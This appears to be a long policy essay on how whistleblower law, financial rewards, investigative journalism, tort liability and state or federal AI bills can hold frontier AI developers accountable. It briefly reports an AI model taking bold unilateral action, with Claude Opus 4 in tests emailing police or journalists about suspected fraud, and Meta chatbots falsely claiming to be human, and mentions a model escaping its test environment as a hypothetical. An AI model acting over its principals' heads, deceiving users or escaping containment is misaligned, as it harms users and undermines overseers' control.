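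In an analysis from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative and the research group CARMA, Gitau and colleagues support the bill but recommend deleting the phrase "failure to appropriately respond." The bill protects reports of such a failure to respond to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Suppose an engineer finds that a model can escape its test environment, and the company holds a meeting and promises a review. If the company then fires the engineer for telling a senator, it can argue that it had responded appropriately and that the report was therefore never protected. The engineer would have to justify believing both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. No comparable federal law requires the second part, and courts might take years to settle what it means.

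S. 1792 would also leave many outside evaluators unprotected. Developers let researchers from independent organisations test models before release, often without paying them. If an unpaid researcher revealed that a developer had reported only its flattering results, the developer could cut off the researcher's access without breaking the law, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also cover violations of state AI laws, since a federal bill limited to violations of federal law would not protect an employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

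Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer. If the company fires them for speaking out, they may have to leave the country long before they can win a case. The analysis proposes letting them stay and work while a complaint is pending.

Even a well-protected employee has to show why the company acted against them. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the executive had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. S. 1792 would make this easier by requiring the employee to show only that speaking out contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the company acted within 90 days of the report, as a California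 law already does. The question of motive also arises over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which the company says had nothing to do with safety concerns.

S. 1792 would also stop companies from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but companies could still ask employees to sign one. An employee who believes the agreement is binding may never speak out. In financial markets, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits the agreement itself if it impedes reports to the agency. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million because its settlements had discouraged clients from contacting the SEC. A similar rule for AI would have applied to contracts like OpenAI's even if nobody had tested them.

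### Whether rewards bring out more information

None of these laws and bills pays whistleblowers, but two older American programmes do. The SEC gives a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In the 2024 financial year such suits brought in more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion recovered under the Act.

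These totals don't show how many people would have come forward without a reward. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

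In 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act across the country. The law is the same everywhere, but some federal appeals courts interpret it more generously for whistleblowers than others. Where the expected reward was higher, people filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

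British financial regulators were more sceptical in 2014. They found no evidence that US rewards for whistleblowers increased the number or quality of reports, and they worried that rewards would draw employees away from internal channels. The SEC's records offer some reassurance about internal reporting, because in most years about three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the matter at work. But those figures exclude insiders whose reports did not lead to awards.

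Retaliation is common enough to deter people. In the 2010 study, 82% of the named employees said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These employees had accused large companies of serious fraud, so the figure probably overstates the risk of raising a smaller problem. In a separate study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, employees reported more safety problems to the government. The benefits made losing a job less costly but did not reward reporting, so the result suggests that many employees keep quiet because they cannot afford to be fired.

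AI engineers can use existing reward programmes only in special cases, such as when a developer lies to investors or makes false safety claims to sell a model to the government. Menin has proposed giving AI whistleblowers in New York City a share of any fines. A similar scheme would be weak under SB 53 because its fines are so low. A 30% share of the $1 million maximum is $300,000. An employee with $2 million in shares and a 15% chance of losing them would face an expected loss of the same amount, and so would only break even if the report were certain to bring the maximum fine. In the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of sales would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. A 10% share would be worth $30 million, but European law does not offer whistleblowers a share.

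### Shares and shrinking staffs

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in shares or similar. S. 1792 would give a fired whistleblower double back pay, but courts disagree about whether pay includes shares the employee has not yet fully earned. If half the engineer's pay is in shares and the court counts only salary, double back pay for a year comes to about $557,000. That is the same amount the engineer lost and the company saved, so the doubling would only make up for the missing shares. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the bill explicitly include shares in back pay.

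This change would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a disclosure lowers the company's value by 10%. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 even if the company treats them well. Their colleagues lose money too, and may show their resentment. Whistleblower laws cannot prevent this, because it can happen without any retaliation. Nearly everyone at the company is affected, which makes share ownership a common cause of silence. The effect should weaken when employees can sell their shares and invest elsewhere, as they usually can some time after a company lists on a stock exchange. Once the company is listed, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who report that it has misled its shareholders, including about safety.

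Automation may reduce the number of people who could speak out. If 100 employees know about a danger and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87%. If AI systems take over most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to 18%. To make up the difference, each of the ten would have to be about nine times as likely to report it. They might be somewhat more willing, since they couldn't count on one of many colleagues to do it. But a company looking for the source of a leak would also have only ten people to question.

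AI systems could in principle report wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed law enforcement or journalists about apparent fraud when its instructions encouraged it to take bold action. But the developer controls what the model can send and could train it not to report. A model can also misread a situation and accuse innocent people. Keeping humans involved is probably the better remedy. The SAFE AI Act, one of the December bills, would let federal officials require developers to keep a set level of human oversight over AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated research.

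### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. Executives fear that broad protection would let staff give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, and would make their companies unmanageable. Disclosure can also be dangerous. A document showing that a model can help make a weapon may include instructions for making it, and an engineer who publicises a security flaw before the company has fixed it may help somebody steal the model. If managers expect every internal argument to reach a newspaper, they may also stop writing things down or tell fewer people about problems, which would leave employees with less to disclose.

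These arguments are much weaker against confidential reports to officials. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act already reflects this. Since 2016 it has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That condition could exclude an AI employee who needs to reveal a secret to explain a danger that breaks no law.

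Protecting employees who go public is harder to justify than protecting those who report to officials. Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public after other channels have failed, when those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but never if the information is classified. A developer could reply that employees would be the ones judging whether the danger was imminent, and that a frightened engineer might be wrong. An official can drop a mistaken report, but nobody can take back a published method for building a weapon. However, the employee may not need to publish the method, because a reporter can tell the public that a model failed a safety test without printing the model's answers.

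## The case for investigative reporting and what the press depends on

Reporters can only publish, so a story restrains a developer by giving other people a reason to act. Customers may leave, engineers may take jobs elsewhere, lawmakers may open an inquiry, and injured people may learn that they have someone to sue. The effect can begin before publication, because reporters check a story partly by asking the company to respond to it. The company then knows a story is coming and has a few days to change something.

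### Three investigations and what followed

In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories, which helped win a 2026 prize. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had reported that some of the bots resembled children. But Meta could have passed such conversations off as malfunctions. Reuters had a document of more than 200 pages, approved by Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

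Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, and before the story appeared, the company deleted the most embarrassing passages, which allowed romantic role play with children. It kept the rules that let chatbots give false information and flirt with adults. Reuters also reported on a 76-year-old man, confused since a stroke, who had a fatal fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real. The deletions would not have helped him, because the document still did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a person.

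Politicians reacted to the story within days. In a letter dated the day after publication, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) told the company to preserve its records and hand over documents. A group of senators then sent Meta detailed questions, including what it had changed in its policies that year (Office of Senator Schatz (2025)). 404 Media reported that less than two weeks after the story, 44 attorneys general warned 11 companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. According to CADE's *Political backlash mounts as Meta revises AI safety policies*, Meta then limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity as an interim measure.

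Official inquiries moved more slowly. In September, Hawley demanded documents from five companies (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its own review, but eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* described it as fact-finding rather than enforcement.

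Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether in January 2026, a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026)). The trial may well have influenced that decision more than Reuters' story from the previous summer. Internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit also added to Reuters' findings. They suggested that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbots despite warnings from safety staff, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

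A second investigation concerned OpenAI's decision not to warn the police about a ChatGPT user. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* then revealed that OpenAI had known about the suspect's violent conversations with ChatGPT since June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* recounts that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI had banned the account, and it contacted the police after the shooting (Fortune (2026)). Investigators may therefore have known about the account before the public did, but the *Journal* revealed the internal debate.

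Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister said the government would regulate if the company did not change. OpenAI soon wrote to the AI minister that if it discovered the same account today, it would report it to the police. The company also promised to report credible threats even when they named no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

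It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the press. OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had loosened its criteria for calling the police "several months ago", which would mean before the story was published, but it did not give a date when reporters asked (Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The summons to Ottawa and the promise to work with the Canadian government clearly came after publication.

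Publicity can also push officials towards a poor remedy. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should make AI companies more open about their practices instead of having them report more users to the police. A story about one missed warning naturally leads politicians to demand more warnings to the police, which would also expose many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

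Reuters' later stories about Meta, which covered advertisements rather than chatbots, show most clearly what reporters can add when regulators are struggling. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. According to an internal document, this was almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

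Meta also worked out which terms regulators searched for in its public ad library. Staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, which left fewer for the regulators to find. An inspector could have searched the library every week without learning this. The leaked documents exposed it. After Reuters asked about scams in Singapore, the authorities there demanded a formal explanation from Meta.

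### What it costs to silence the press

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2005) models how a government might suppress bad news without censoring anyone, by paying newspapers or doing favours for their owners. The same reasoning can apply to a company. Suppose a story would cost a developer $50 million, and an outlet that published it alone would earn $2 million from the extra readers. If ten outlets all publish it, they share those readers and earn $200,000 each.

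The developer cannot silence them for $200,000 each, however. An outlet that expects the other nine to stay quiet could publish alone and earn the full $2 million, so it will not accept less. The developer therefore has to pay each outlet as if no other outlet had the story, and silencing all ten costs $20 million. The press stays independent if

n ≥ r / (τ × a)

Here n is the number of outlets, r is what the developer would lose, a is what a sole publisher would gain, and τ is what the developer must spend to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. If the developer can hand over cash, τ is 1 and it takes 25 outlets to make buying their silence too expensive. If it has to disguise the payment and wastes half the money, τ is 2 and 13 outlets are enough.

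| Outlets with the story | Each outlet's gain if all publish | Cost of silencing all (τ = 1) | Cost of silencing all (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $400,000 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $200,000 | $20 million | $40 million |
| 13 | about $154,000 | $26 million | $52 million |
| 25 | $80,000 | $50 million | $100 million |

The basic model assumes that every outlet has the same news and can prove it. But an investigation of an AI company often starts with one source and one reporter, so the table's top row best describes the developer's situation. Competition still helps, because if an editor drops a story, the source can take it to a rival. The rival, however, needs reporters who can understand the documents and lawyers who can defend the story. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigating, and only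 the best equipped are worth capturing. The number of outlets that write about AI may therefore matter less than the much smaller number that could have understood Meta's 200 pages and defended a story about them.

A developer can also reward outlets with access, such as interviews or early use of a new model, which costs it almost nothing. In Besley and Prat's model, access silences the press only if an interview that every outlet receives is still worth more to an outlet than being the only one to publish the bad news. With many outlets this is rarely true, because few readers want another interview with the same executive. But the model treats this as a single choice. Access is probably a stronger influence in practice than the model implies, because a reporter who covers one company needs its cooperation every week and may get a major leak only once in several years.

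### Evidence from closed newspapers and car recalls

When a local newspaper closes, companies nearby seem to behave worse. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 factories, shops and other sites owned by listed American companies. It compared sites that lost a local newspaper between 2003 and 2015 with sites that did not. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

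Economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lead struggling companies to cut corners. To separate the effect of closures from that of decline, Heese and colleagues looked at closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety. Violations rose after those closures too. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, which supports Besley and Prat's emphasis on having several outlets. Earlier studies are less encouraging. One found that companies did not change executives' pay after critical coverage, and another found that local papers wrote too favourably about local companies, apparently because the papers wanted their advertising.

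The closure study counted only violations that led a federal agency to impose a penalty, so it shows newspapers restraining companies while regulators were also enforcing the rules. If the agencies had stopped enforcing them, the recorded violations would have fallen to zero whatever the companies did. The result is good evidence that the press helps a stretched regulator, but it provides little evidence about whether the press can replace a captured one.

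Advertisers can weaken reporting even at newspapers that survive. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, by Beattie and co-authors, examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a good test because readers want to know about dangerous cars and manufacturers would rather they didn't. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition for readers reduced this bias, but competition with online platforms for advertising increased it.

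If a newspaper ignores a car recall, drivers can still learn of it from the manufacturer or the government. AI developers have few comparable duties to announce defects, so if a newspaper decides not to pursue a story about one, the defect may never become public.

### Newsrooms that take developers' money, or sue for it

AI companies now pay publishers directly. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or around 0.6% of News Corp's revenue, but most of it is profit because the articles already exist. Reuters agreed in October 2024 to supply news for Meta's chatbot. In Besley and Prat's terms, such a licence lowers the transaction cost τ, because it gives a developer a legal and convenient way to pass money to a publisher.

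Reuters exposed Meta's chatbot rules, and the *Journal* revealed OpenAI's silence about the Tumbler Ridge suspect, even though each company was paying the outlet or its owner. This is reassuring, but nobody can count the stories that other newsrooms chose not to pursue. No published study appears to have measured whether licensing deals change coverage. A researcher could compare outlets before and after they signed, as Heese and colleagues did with newspaper closures. But the comparison would be difficult because the large publishers signed within a couple of years of one another, while AI was becoming a much bigger story.

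Other publishers have the opposite interest. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The paper that reported on OpenAI's dismissed safety warnings could therefore win money from the company. It also licenses its work to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. A sceptical reader could suspect that the *Times* is too hard on OpenAI and too easy on Anthropic. But publishers have different conflicts of interest, which is less dangerous than if they all had the same one. If a paper that is suing OpenAI and a paper whose owner is paid by OpenAI report the same facts, there is good reason to believe them.

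Nearly every publisher is losing readers to chatbots and AI summaries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. Publishers that depend on these clicks earn less from each story. In the example above, if the value of an exclusive fell from $2 million to $1 million, it would take 50 outlets instead of 25 to make silence too expensive, while the number of outlets was shrinking. Google also develops frontier models, so a publisher might hesitate to offend it even if Google never punished anyone for a critical story.

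Ownership can create a closer tie. Besley and Prat expect outlets to be easier to influence when their owners have other businesses that could benefit. Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, founded Amazon and remains one of its largest shareholders. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology, and promised to leave its editorial decisions alone. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, an OpenAI employee with a document that could damage the company would be unwise to take it to TBPN.

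Philanthropists pay for some of the most detailed reporting on AI, and they have their own views on the subject. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and supports AI reporters at other outlets, has received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. OpenAI has also funded journalism, including $5 million to the American Journalism Project in 2023. Such grants can pay for months of work that advertising would not cover. They probably influence reporters' choice of subjects more than their conclusions, so an outlet funded by people worried about catastrophe may give less attention to subjects such as working conditions or copyright.

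Editors reply that reporters have no part in business deals and that business staff have no say over stories. Many also disclose the connection. Vox notes in its articles about OpenAI that its parent company has a partnership with the developer, and the *Times* mentions its lawsuit. Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, less than two weeks before its parent announced that partnership.

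The editors' reply is convincing for a single story, because an editor with a strong document has good professional reasons to print it. It is less convincing for budgets, because the executives who negotiate licences also decide how many investigative reporters the company can afford. They can underfund reporting on a subject without interfering in any article. American newspapers have also long claimed to keep advertisers out of the newsroom, yet those that ran more car advertisements wrote less about recalls.

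### Pressure on reporters and their sources

American law protects publishers well once they have a story. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue for defamation have had to prove that the publisher knew a damaging claim was false or seriously doubted it. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures, and a famous AI company would probably have to meet the same standard. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio station that broadcast an illegally recorded call of public importance, because the station played no part in the recording. A reporter who receives a leaked safety report without helping to steal it would therefore have a strong defence.

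A news outlet can win a lawsuit and still face large legal bills. Most states have laws that let judges quickly dismiss lawsuits aimed at silencing public debate and make the losing plaintiff pay the legal costs, but Congress has passed no federal version. A large newspaper can afford several years in court better than a newsletter with three employees. In 2016 the website Gawker went bankrupt after it lost a $140 million privacy case that the investor Peter Thiel had secretly financed. Frontier developers and their founders are rich enough to finance lawsuits that could bankrupt most of the outlets that cover them.

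Sources have much less protection. *Bartnicki* does not protect an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement to provide the document. Nearly every state lets reporters refuse to name a source in at least some circumstances, but there is no federal shield law. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about crimes. If a developer persuaded prosecutors that a leaker had stolen trade secrets, a reporter might have to choose between naming the leaker and going to jail.

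Developers can also look for a reporter's sources without approaching the reporter, through the same discovery process that can expose developers' secrets to victims. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. The head of one, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Whatever the motive, such demands may deter people from talking to reporters.

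Officials sometimes act against journalists too. Germany's financial regulator, for example, filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists over their reporting on the payments company Wirecard. European law has since given journalists more protection. The European Media Freedom Act, in force since August 2025, restricts the authorities' power to make journalists reveal their sources. A separate directive lets courts dismiss abusive cross-border lawsuits early.

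### Claims that a reporter cannot check

Reporters can test a product that anyone can use. Four months after the 76-year-old man's death, a Reuters journalist chatted with the same Meta character, which again claimed to be real and suggested a date at a bar in Manhattan. The journalist did not have to trust a source for that part of the story. Reporters cannot run a model that the company has not released. A leaked test result might come from an early version that engineers have since fixed, or from a test designed to provoke bad behaviour, and reporters have to rely on people with access to the model to tell them.

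A company can dispute what its documents show even when they are genuine. Meta said that the advertising documents gave a selective view and that its estimate of 10% of revenue was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but it refused to provide a better figure. Reuters could only print the estimate alongside the denial, since no one outside Meta had the data needed to resolve the dispute.

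It can be even harder for reporters to establish who made a decision. Thirty people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in September 2026, adding to seven lawsuits that other victims' families had filed in April. They claim that public relations officials under the executive Chris Lehane overruled OpenAI investigators who wanted to alert the police. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Without another document or a witness willing to be named, a reporter can do little more than publish both accounts. The victims' lawyers may be able to use discovery to find out who made the decision.

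## Two views against relying on these checks

Few critics think that lawsuits, insurers, insiders and reporters do no good. Some argue that only rules set before a model's release can prevent the gravest harms. Others think that having many uncoordinated checks holds back useful work, and that a national standard or an official certificate should replace some of them.

### Harms that nobody can undo

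If an AI agent steals money, a court can order its developer to repay it, which leaves the victim roughly where they started. But money can't bring back someone who has died, and a developer can't recall a model once strangers have copied its weights. Companies also learn from court rulings on past accidents what care they must take to avoid more. If the first serious accident is an engineered pandemic, a ruling will come too late to help prevent it.

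Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They describe how regulators could act before anyone is hurt. Regulators could set safety standards and monitor whether developers meet them. They could also require a licence to develop or release especially dangerous models, and refuse to grant it.

Delay weakens lawsuits even when the harm is reversible. It gives developers time to release newer models and reduces the threat of damages. A company that expects to earn 20% a year on its money would value $1 billion due in five years at about $400 million today ($1 billion ÷ 1.2⁵), unless the court added interest.

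Some harms, such as election interference, have no suitable plaintiff, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. A faulty model that costs 50 million people $20 each does $1 billion of harm, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action, in which one case represents many victims, can help when their situations are similar, but it is harder to organise when they live under different states' laws. A regulator could require developers to guard against election interference whether or not anyone could sue.

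Liability also leaves each developer to judge its own risks, so the most optimistic one may go ahead when the others hold back. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to be won by whoever most overestimates what is for sale. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would earn $60 million but cause $100 million in damages on average. A well-informed developer that expected to pay would not release it. Now suppose ten developers estimate the damages independently, and each has a 10% chance of putting them below $60 million:

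Chance that at least one releases the model: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes are probably not independent. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 10%, but whenever it happened, all ten would release the model. A rule that binds every developer prevents the most optimistic one from deciding for everybody.

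### Reporting as a first rule

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with a more modest rule than a licence, requiring developers to report risks and incidents, because nobody has good data on which AI safeguards work. For two decades American regulators assumed that private companies, led by insurers, would collect such data on cyberattacks. It was 2022 before Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff expected the duty to take effect in 2026. They think that if it had begun 20 years earlier, officials and insurers would now know much more about which defences work.

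Compulsory reports would help the other checks, since victims, insurers and reporters all lack information, but they would not stop a release. Schwarcz and Wolff also concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require, which is a problem for anyone who wants binding rules now. An official who does not know which tests matter might license a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and a captured official might license whatever the developer proposed. The irreversibility argument is a good reason for someone to have the power to stop a release, but it does not show that a regulator would use that power well.

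### How much the threat of damages can prevent

Defenders of liability reply that it helps prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test its model before release, and an insurer can make those tests a condition of cover. The reply is convincing for harms that a developer can foresee and afford to pay for.

Liability is a much weaker check on the gravest harms. Damages beyond the combined assets of the developer and its insurer add no further deterrence for either. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe has little fear of being sued. Weil, who generally favours liability, adds that the legal system might not function after some catastrophes, in which case nobody could collect damages.

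Employees and reporters don't need a solvent defendant, but they can only warn people. A judge can order a company to stop, but rarely does so based on a disputed forecast. Some official probably needs clear authority to intervene when a catastrophe is imminent. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

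The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on that ground. If the Secretary were captured or hesitated, no other federal official could step in. Giving one person this power prevents contradictory orders but gives up the protection of several independent checks.

Internal documents could help show how much protection the country needs beyond liability. Evidence that executives often delayed models because of lawsuits or insurers' demands would strengthen the case for relying on those checks. The case for binding rules would be stronger if companies with a lot to lose in court kept releasing models despite serious warnings, or if government testers repeatedly found dangers that developers had missed. The pattern of accidents also matters, because courts and insurers have time to learn if small accidents usually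 come before large ones, but not if models behave well until they cause a disaster.

### The case for a single standard

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has also argued for one national rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

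A developer usually sells the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the rest. Lawsuits make the rules harder to predict. One jury might decide that a model refuses too few requests and another that its warnings are inadequate, and neither would consider what the other had demanded. Juries also hear from the person a model injured, but seldom from the people who would lose a useful product if the developer withdrew it.

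However, different rules do not always conflict. A developer that reports safety incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's longer one. Rules conflict only when one state requires what another forbids, for example if one made developers keep users' conversations for investigators and another made them delete the same records.

The cost of complying with many sets of rules falls hardest on small companies. If each state's rules cost $2 million a year to follow, the rules of all 50 states would cost $100 million. That is 1% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and twice the sales of a company that sells $50 million. The argument is therefore less persuasive from frontier developers than from start-ups. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirements would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

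### Ball's private governance

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, objects both to relying on lawsuits and to a central government regulator. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a traditional agency would adapt too slowly and that giving one agency so much control is politically unwise. Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over its customers' misuse of its models.

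Ball wants to try several approaches because nobody yet knows which one works. The private bodies would examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. Ball thinks this approach would last longer than rules for particular models, since developers change their models almost weekly. Many legal definitions of a frontier model missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from a later stage of training. A private body could also help developers share safety research that they might hesitate to exchange directly for fear of breaking antitrust law.

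The protection from lawsuits, known as a safe harbour, would be limited. If a criminal used a certified model to write a virus, the victims could not sue the developer for having weak safeguards, but they apparently still could if the model attacked them without any customer asking it to. Ball would also leave civil rights and consumer protection statutes in place, so state attorneys general could still bring many of their current claims.

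Ball's scheme is an alternative to relying on the courts, but it is voluntary, so developers have more reason to join the more they expect to lose in lawsuits. Suppose meeting the heightened standard costs a developer $50 million a year. If it expects to pay $80 million a year over customers' misuse, joining saves it $30 million. If it expects to pay only $20 million, it is better off staying out, unless it values the certificate for other reasons.

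A safe harbour also removes a reason to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a new safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million in damages from misuse. An uncertified developer that expects to pay those damages should adopt it. A certified developer would gain nothing in court by adopting it, and might wait until its private certifier required it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that safe harbours of this kind could freeze safety practices before people understand AI safety well. They object more strongly to unconditional immunity, which would also protect careless developers.

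### Certification in the states

Weil reports that Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom backed California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from tort claims if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session, so Californians can sue developers as before.

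Connecticut passed a milder version in the spring of 2026. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a multi-year pilot. A certificate from an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not prevent anyone from suing. A victim could still argue that the verifier had overlooked an obvious danger. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

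IAPP's *A view from DC* identified independent audits as the main feature distinguishing the Illinois legislature's SB 315 from the laws in California and New York. The next proposal in Congress would have required such audits nationally.

### What Congress proposed to override

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant everything a company did to a model before release, including deciding whether it was safe enough. The ban could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

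The draft expressly preserved state common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence, and state laws about models already in use. So injured people could still have sued, and states could still have regulated how companies sold chatbots. But state officials would have lost most of their power to demand safety information before a release. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, labor groups and Democrats in Congress objected to overriding state laws, while Republicans worried that regulation would hurt innovation.

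The FRONTIER Act followed in July with a narrower override. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. States could still have protected children, regulated the businesses and people who use AI, and enforced general laws that do not single out AI developers. This override had no expiry date. The bill did not make clear whether obligations already in force, such as California's, counted as new.

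Unlike the June draft, the July bill did not mention the common law. Negligence is a general law, so most injury claims would probably have survived. But the bill would have overridden any state "requirement" in the three areas, and the Supreme Court has sometimes read that word to include the duties that courts enforce in lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a patient's injury claims over a heart catheter because the federal government had approved the device. A developer could have used that precedent against a claim that it failed to warn the public of a catastrophic risk, since such a warning is a kind of disclosure. The developer might well have lost that argument, but making it could have added years to a case.

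Neither version has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. That month LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By early December its sponsors had revised it so that it would no longer override stricter state laws. The revised bill would give developers some common rules, but not the single rulebook that the industry wants.

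### The President's order against state laws

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

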